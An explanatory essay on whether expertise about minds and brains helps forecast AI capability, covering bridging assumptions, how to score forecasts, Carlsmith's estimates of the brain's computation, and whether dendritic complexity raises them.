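# Whether cognitive science and neuroscience expertise helps forecast general AI capability

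## How facts about minds become forecasts about machines

Researchers who study minds and brains have made forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Some estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. Others argued that machines of a certain design would never learn grammar, or never reason, because people do these things in ways that those machines can't. For a long time people were the only example of general intelligence available to study, so it was natural to ask those who studied people what a machine would need.

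Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember, reason and use language, mostly through behavioural experiments and computer models of behaviour. Linguists study language itself, including how sounds form words, how words form sentences, and how children learn both. Neuroscientists study the brain and nervous system, from the chemistry of single cells to the activity of whole brain regions. The fields overlap. Psycholinguists, for example, may time how long people take to read an awkward sentence.

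The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, send out brief electrical pulses called spikes. At each synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists generally think this is a large part of learning.

An artificial neural network resembles this in outline only. It is a computer program made of simple units in layers. As Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, describes the design, data enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at an output layer. Each unit takes numbers x from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight w, adds the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple rule f to the total:

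output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and b is zero, the total is −2. A common rule turns every negative total into zero, so this unit would output zero. The weights and constants are the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and people often compare them loosely with synapses.

The parameters usually start random, and training sets them. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The program then repeats this with the next batch, an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further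 to follow instructions, reason and use other software.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Each weight in the formula above requires about two FLOP, one to multiply and one to add. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures how fast a computer runs. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model, however long that takes. Because FLOP/s is a rate and training compute is a total, a forecaster who starts with the brain's FLOP/s needs a further argument to estimate a machine's training compute.

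### The bridging assumption

These forecasters start with a fact about minds or brains and draw a conclusion about what machines will or will not do. The inference depends on a premise connecting the two, the bridging assumption, which they often leave unstated.

In an example with an invented number, a neuroscientist estimates that the part of the brain that recognises faces does the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s. She forecasts that machines will recognise faces as well as people do once computers of that speed are cheap, and not before. Even if her estimate is excellent, the forecast depends on the premise that a machine needs about as much arithmetic as the brain for the same job. A machine might need far less if neurons are inefficient or engineers find a shorter method, or far more if the engineers' method is inefficient. It is also possible that no amount of arithmetic will be enough until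 somebody finds a method that works.

In an invented example, a psychologist finds that people use a mental map to get around a town. He points out that language models receive strings of words and that their designers gave them no map. He forecasts that no language model will give correct directions between two places unless somebody has already described the route to it. The bridging assumption is that finding a new route requires a map and that training on text cannot produce one. Either part could be false even if his experiments on people were sound.

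This step is harder to spot in real arguments. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend identifying the unstated premise, because the disagreement is usually about that. One of their examples is a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, its Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that a person can see that such a sentence is true, so no machine can equal a human mind. As Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct it, the hidden premise is that a program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner who has drawn every consequence of his axioms than like a human being, who contradicts himself and carries on. One can accept Gödel's theorem and still reject this premise.

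Optimists also relied on bridging assumptions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this confidence to two premises about minds, neither of which was obviously wrong in 1955. The first was that human intuition about which tasks are hard also applies to computers. Since computers could already do difficult mathematics, ordinary English seemed feasible. The second was that most of the brain's processing was dispensable, which the organisers had to assume because the IBM 701, a computer of the period, had 73,728 bits of memory.

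Researchers still use premises of this sort. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles for human terms applied to language models and identified five assumptions behind them, including that a model must reason in natural language and that tests written for people are the right tests for it. They grant that such assumptions are often useful. Some bridging assumptions also turn out to be true.

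### What the brain does, what a machine must do, what a network will not do

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the brain does something a certain way, that a machine must do it the same way, and that a particular kind of network will not do it.

Experiments on people and animals can establish how the brain does something, but they cannot show that a machine must do it the same way. That would require ruling out every other way of getting the same result, and the brain is one solution among an unknown number. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that things built quite differently can perform the same function, as corkscrews of different designs do.

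There are also reasons to expect the solutions to differ. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication, including rapid learning, the ability to break a problem into parts, and the capacity to build up culture over generations. A machine that can take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and can pass everything it has learned to an exact copy, works under different limits and may not need the abilities people evolved to cope with theirs. Where the limits are the same, as for a robot that has to learn from a few trials, the human solution is arguably a better guide.

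Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of dismissing a machine's method because people do not use it. In their example, a network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that had only memorised a table of sums would not, since it would fail on any sum outside the table. They accept human thought as the place to start looking, but see no reason to make it a condition that every competent system has to meet, even if it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language.

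Showing that a kind of network will not do something requires evidence about that kind of network. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work on transformers, the design behind most language models, according to which a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately. This result does not rely on any facts about brains. However, a model that first writes out intermediate steps can solve more of these problems, both in theory and in practice.

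Most claims about what networks cannot do have rested on failed tests rather than proofs, and a failed test is weaker evidence than it looks. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. More computation can also turn a failure into a success without any change to a model's parameters. An experimental model that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer rounds got a common-sense puzzle wrong after a few rounds and right after several more.

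The comparison can also be wrong about humans. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), also by Millière, applies it to grammar tests, where a critic may demand near-perfect scores from a network but excuse people's errors as lapses that don't reflect what they know.

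Even so, not every success can be taken at face value. In 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could work out what a character in a story falsely believes about as well as a nine-year-old. Ullman then altered the stories slightly, without changing the required inference, and the model failed. Millière concludes that passing one test is poor evidence of the ability behind it. A model counts as having the ability when it still passes after changes of that kind.

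### How to score a forecast

A scoreable forecast is a claim whose content and date or condition are definite enough for later events to show it right or wrong. To score one, a reader has to establish what the forecaster said, when, about which systems, under what conditions, and what happened. The reader has to take the wording from a record made at the time. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people misremember their past forecasts as better than they were, and that anyone who knows the outcome finds it hard to see how open the question once was.

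Many forecasts are too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found some that anyone could check, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. He could not check others, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether that description would cover a chess program, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be judged if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result.

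That exception is useful for the vague claims that are common in writing about minds, such as the claim that machines will never really understand what they read. If the author tied understanding to a specific task, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar story, one can check whether machines can do it. If the author did not, and reasonable readers interpret the claim differently, it is left unscored rather than counted as a failure.

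An undated claim can be settled in only one direction. A single counterexample refutes "no neural network will ever do this", but no amount of waiting confirms it. Likewise, "some machine will do this one day" stays open until a machine does it, because without a deadline the claim can't fail.

Armstrong and colleagues go further and extract testable claims even from arguments that contain none. From Lucas they get the modest prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. A critic could extract whatever claim is easiest to refute, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that the original author may disown the result, so an extracted claim is evidence about an argument more than about the person who made it. Sometimes extraction shows that an argument hardly contained a forecast. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but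 this still allows for a program that outperforms every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet.

Whether a result tests a forecast often depends on which systems and conditions the forecast covered. The success of a very large language model does not refute a forecast about the small networks of the 1980s, unless the forecaster claimed that size would make no difference. Similarly, a model that also learned from images does not test a forecast about networks that learn from text alone. The outcome and the bridging assumption about minds and machines also need to be judged separately, because a forecaster can get a date right for a bad reason.

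A forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in January 2026 is a good example because it had a quantity, a date, a degree of confidence and a simple trend to compare it with. Most forecasts about minds and machines don't have all of these. Cotra was forecasting the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures for each model. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated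 AI capabilities (again)*).

Even here the measurement is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

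By late 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). By then, a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, had also proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Armstrong and colleagues had used the hypothesis in 2014 as their example of a problem whose solution date is hard to predict. Models remained weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks models completed reliably in everyday research work inside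 OpenAI and Google were more than thirty times shorter than benchmark-based estimates would suggest.

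## Estimating how much computation the brain performs

Turing (1950) used estimates of the brain's storage capacity to judge how much storage a computer would need to do well at the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and Turing leaned towards the low end. He believed that visual impressions took up most of this storage and the higher kinds of thinking only a very small part. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, at least against a blind man. That is half of what he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He did not expect speed to be a problem, because the computer parts he compared to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

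The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method and suggested writing a simple program that could learn as a child does. The leading language models store far more than 10⁹ binary digits, but a much smaller program that nobody has found might play the imitation game just as well, so their size doesn't refute his estimate.

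In a work published in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's rate of computation, a different quantity from its storage, at about 10¹¹ bits per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) traces this figure to 10¹⁰ nerve cells, each taking in about 14 distinct impressions per second. The cell count was low, as the brain has about 86 billion neurons. More importantly, most later estimators counted synapses instead of cells, and a typical neuron has thousands of synapses.

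The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, began with a piece of nervous tissue whose job he thought he knew. The retina, the layer at the back of the eye that responds to light, sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. On his account each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so a computer that matched the retina would need:

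10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In the mid-1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

Both steps of this calculation are open to objection. The retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to different levels of light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. As for the scaling, Carlsmith finds that the brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the same 10⁹ for the retina gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. Anders Sandberg, who has written on simulating brains, objected to using volume because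 the two tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them understates what the rest of the brain does.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He judged task performance only by inputs and outputs. His sample tasks include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours.

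Carlsmith used four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between brain cells. The functional method takes the computation engineers need to reproduce the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did. The limit method divides the brain's energy supply by the least energy that a step of computation can use. The communication method infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information. Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method and discusses the communication method only briefly.

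He consulted more than 30 experts, and lists 25 under neuroscience and eight under other fields. He chose people who knew something relevant, were willing to talk, or were recommended by another expert, and did not try to make the group representative. He thinks this probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Many of the experts told him that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition people trained in, and wanting their own research to matter. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among a random sample of neuroscientists.

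### Counting spikes at synapses

The central calculation multiplies three quantities. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a spike arrives at each of them between once every ten seconds and once a second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes at synapses per second

He then allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each arriving spike:

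10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this with one addition. The numbers need not be very precise. One study estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

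The high figure of 100 leaves room for what this model omits. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP to reproduce that, plus at least 10 for learning. The rest is a safety margin. Carlsmith says his low and high figures are neither principled nor fully independent of one another. He started from 1 FLOP per spike and noted that allowing a hundred times more would cover various complications, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval.

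A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Although there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, this could still take a lot of computation, because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not any spikes arrive. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Both figures fall within the range for synapses. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires, though his largest doubt about this part of the estimate is whether the dendrites do substantial computation of their own.

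The result also depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith sees no need to count computation for inactive synapses, but some of the experts use time steps by default.

The brain has other ways of signalling, including chemicals that drift between cells, direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith doubts that they add much to the total computation, because most are slower than synapses, less precisely aimed, less common, or less clearly involved in performing tasks. He accepts that some of them still matter to what the brain does.

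### How often neurons fire

Earlier authors had done a similar calculation with higher firing rates. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. He also estimated about 2 × 10¹⁵ from the energy that spikes dissipate, and 10¹² to 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second and got 10¹⁷. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶.

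Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but most rarely do. The table combines different average firing rates with Carlsmith's other figures.

| Average spikes per second | Spikes at synapses per second | FLOP/s at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |

At 100 spikes per second, the lowest estimate is a thousand times Carlsmith's lowest, and the highest is a hundred times his highest.

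The best evidence against the high rates comes from the brain's energy supply. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that one spike, with everything it sets off, uses 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, the substance that carries energy within cells. He estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consumes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules per minute. If the cortex used all of this for spikes, it could produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ of them per second, or roughly 1.5 for each of its 16 billion or so neurons. But it also needs energy to keep its cells alive and ready to fire, and Lennie estimated that neurons actually average 0.16 spikes per second. Even with assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy each spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body.

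Direct recordings had probably misled people because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. With a rate of 1 per second instead of 200, Kurzweil's calculation would give 10¹⁴ operations per second. Knowledge of the brain clearly improved this estimate by correcting a quantity that physiologists can measure. The number of FLOP per spike is much harder to correct this way, because it depends on which details of a synapse a machine could do without.

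### The choice of detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom set out how the cost of imitating a brain grows with the detail of the imitation. These are some of the levels in their table, as Carlsmith reports them:

| What the computer represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemicals taking part in the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |
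| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates are rough. Carlsmith points out that the table's entry for spiking neurons does not follow the method used for the other entries, which would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10¹⁵ components at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second). In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants seemed to agree that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. The lowest and highest estimates in that range differ by a factor of ten million, and the people who attended the workshop were not a random sample.

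Neuroscientists have not settled which level of detail is right. Eve Marder, who studies the small circuit of neurons that drives a crab's stomach, told Carlsmith that you have to know what a circuit does before you can tell which of its details matter, and for most of the brain nobody knows. Experts also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and want to be shown that a detail can safely be left out.

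Someone who does not know how a device works can badly overestimate how much it computes. The V100 graphics chip, for example, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip actually performs. Counting synapses might exaggerate the brain's useful computation for the same reason. There is also some evidence of redundancy in the brain. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe much of the joint activity, and a machine might be able to compute those variables without modelling each cell.

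The range may also be too low, for example if the brain relies on very precisely timed processes or on forms of learning that need more arithmetic than Carlsmith allows. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, is more persuaded by the arguments that less computation would be enough than by the arguments that a machine must have more.

### What the other methods add

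The other methods partly avoid the question of detail, but each makes its own assumption. Neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. Carlsmith estimates that two of them would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He takes this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The evidence is weak because the networks' designers were trying to predict spikes accurately and had not shown that networks of that size were necessary.

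Carlsmith made a similar estimate from vision. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 because human vision is more reliable, and assumes that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he admits that both adjustments are guesses. He also questions whether it makes sense to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, since the visual cortex also handles prediction, learning and signals related to movement.

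The limit method rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

This would cap the FLOP/s a machine needs if every useful operation in the brain erased at least one bit and one FLOP could replace it. Neither assumption is a law of physics, because in principle a computer can do long calculations while erasing very little. But such machines are extremely hard to build, and the brain doesn't appear to be one. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Carlsmith therefore thinks it very unlikely that a machine would need more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, although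 the brain's evident inefficiency persuades him more than Landauer's principle itself does.

For the communication method, he cites AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. It treated the brain as a network passing 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ messages per second. Eight large supercomputers had performed around 500 to 600 FLOP per comparable message, and applying the same ratio to the brain gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes that brains and supercomputers have a similar ratio of computation to communication, which nobody has shown.

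### Enough and required

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

An amount of computation can be enough to match the brain without being the minimum required. Carlsmith illustrates this with a bridge. If the only existing brick bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, if a model of the brain that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do everything a person does, 10¹⁵ would be enough, but a machine that worked on other principles might do it with a thousandth of that. To show that a machine requires some amount, one would have to rule out every method that uses less. If the old bridge were made of steel, no single number of bricks would be equivalent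 to it, and for the same reason Carlsmith declines to name a number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain.

The running cost of a language model follows from its size and speed, with no need for evidence from biology. A model performs about two FLOP for each parameter it uses whenever it produces a piece of a word, plus some further arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. Suppose a model used 10¹² parameters and produced 50 pieces of words per second, both round numbers chosen for the example. It would need about:

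2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is a tenth of the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. At the same speed, a model would need 10¹³ parameters to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 10¹⁹ to reach 10²¹.

But whoever runs the model chooses its speed, so comparing total computation can be more informative. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a 40-hour week. With the same amount of computation, the model in the example could produce about 70 million tokens (pieces of words), far more than anyone writes in a week.

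If a machine using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less could do everything people can do, that would prove that 10¹⁵ is enough. Success at one task proves this only for that task. The computers that run today's language models are evidently powerful enough for week-long software tasks, but Carlsmith's claim covers everything the brain can do. A model's failures are even weaker evidence about the estimate, because better software might succeed on the same computer. The claim about 10²¹ is easier to test, since a machine that matched people at everything while using less would show that more isn't needed.

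FLOP/s also leaves out memory and bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data. One V100 chip nominally supplies a tenth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 such chips, which would then have to exchange data quickly enough to avoid sitting idle. When Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every time step.

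The largest omission is training compute. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train it, a billion times as much.

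## Whether complex neurons raise the estimate

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain depends on the assumption that a neuron mostly adds up its inputs. Much of his doubt about this assumption concerned the dendrites, the branches that hold almost all of a neuron's synapses. If dendrites do a lot of computation, one neuron might compute as much as a whole artificial neural network, and the range could be thousands of times too low.

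### What a point neuron leaves out

A point neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold, regardless of where on the cell the inputs arrive. In a real neuron, location matters because signals fade as they travel along a dendrite and can strengthen or weaken each other when they meet. Dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises and can start a spike inside the dendrite. Pyramidal cells are the most common neurons in the cortex, and *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* distinguishes local spikes in their outer branches from larger calcium spikes in the tuft at the top of the cell.

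According to *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses*, experiments and models suggest that inputs on different dendrites of a pyramidal cell add up, while neighbouring inputs on the same dendrite combine along an S-shaped curve. A few neighbouring inputs have little effect, a few more have a large effect, and beyond that the effect levels off. Suppose a neuron has two branches, each of which responds only if at least three spikes reach it at once. Four spikes on one branch will trigger it, but two spikes on each branch will trigger neither. A point neuron would respond the same way in both cases because it receives four spikes in each.

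A neuron of this kind works like a small two-layer network, with the branches as hidden units and the cell body as the output. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues compared such a network with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell that received widely varied patterns of input. Carlsmith reports that the two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variance in the modelled cell's behaviour, and a one-layer network 82 percent. Ignoring the dendrites therefore tripled the unexplained variance, from 6 percent to 18, though the simpler network still captured most of the cell's behaviour.

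Most of what neuroscientists knew about active dendrites came from rodents. Human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite each, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from these cells in slices of human brain tissue and found a previously undescribed kind of dendritic spike. The spikes continued when the researchers kept sodium out of the dendrites and stopped only when the researchers blocked calcium. In a computer model the team built from the measurements, dendrites could compute XOR, an operation researchers had thought required a network of neurons (Medical Xpress, 2020).

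XOR means "one or the other but not both". A point neuron with two inputs cannot compute it. To fire for either input alone, it needs each weight to be above the threshold, and then the two weights together are above it as well. (The threshold can't be negative, or the neuron would fire with no input at all.) But a machine can compute XOR very cheaply. If r is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero, and each input x is 0 or 1, then

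r(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This takes two hidden units and fewer than ten FLOP. The finding shows that a dendrite may do something that no single point neuron can do, but it adds very little to an estimate of the brain's computation.

It is also uncertain how often living brains use this ability. ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, quotes the study's co-author Matthew Larkum as saying that we lack information on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active, and that it is not yet known whether their behaviour is unique to humans. Other recordings suggest that dendrites spike often in living animals. In 2017 Moore and colleagues measured dendritic spike rates five times those in cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so Carlsmith infers that dendritic spikes are probably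 important for something if they are really that frequent.

### A network that imitates one neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They began with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random spike patterns into its 1,278 inputs and recorded the voltage at the cell body and when the cell fired. They then trained a convolutional network to predict both from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond. This kind of network repeats one calculation across a sliding window of recent input.

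The researchers added layers until the predictions were accurate enough, which took five to eight layers and, in most of the networks, about 1,000 units. In an earlier version of the study, a seven-layer network scored 0.9911 on spike prediction. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. It does not mean that 99 percent of the predicted spikes were right, because a neuron is silent most of the time and silence is easy to predict. The same network explained 94.6 percent of the variance in voltage. It also worked on input patterns very different from those it was trained on.

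Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. It lets charged particles into the cell only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together reinforce each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, London said that the relationship between the number of layers and a neuron's complexity is not obvious. A network of 1,000 units does not make the neuron 1,000 times as complex as one unit, and a single very wide layer might eventually do the same job. His team tried many designs, most of which failed, and published its code so that others could look for a smaller one. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay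 pointed out that the study compared one model with another, because nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs. Real neurons may therefore be more complex than the simulated one.

### Two routes to 10²¹ FLOP/s

Carlsmith worked out what the brain would cost if every neuron needed its own copy of the seven-layer network. The first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs by 35 time steps and 128 channels, which comes to about 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add about 3.4 million. He rounded the total to 10 million per millisecond, each with an addition:

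10⁷ multiplications × 2 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron

2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

This is 20,000 times the top of his main range and just above 10²¹ FLOP/s, the level he thought a machine had less than a 10 percent chance of needing. Beniaguev and colleagues found that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated. Carlsmith's very loose estimate for running that simulation for every neuron is 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

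In a 2015 blog post, the deep learning researcher Dettmers had reached a similar figure, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He too treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, but most of his total came from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells each have around 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. Dettmers called the figure a lower bound because it left out learning, the shape of the dendritic tree, and everything that proteins and genes do inside the cell.

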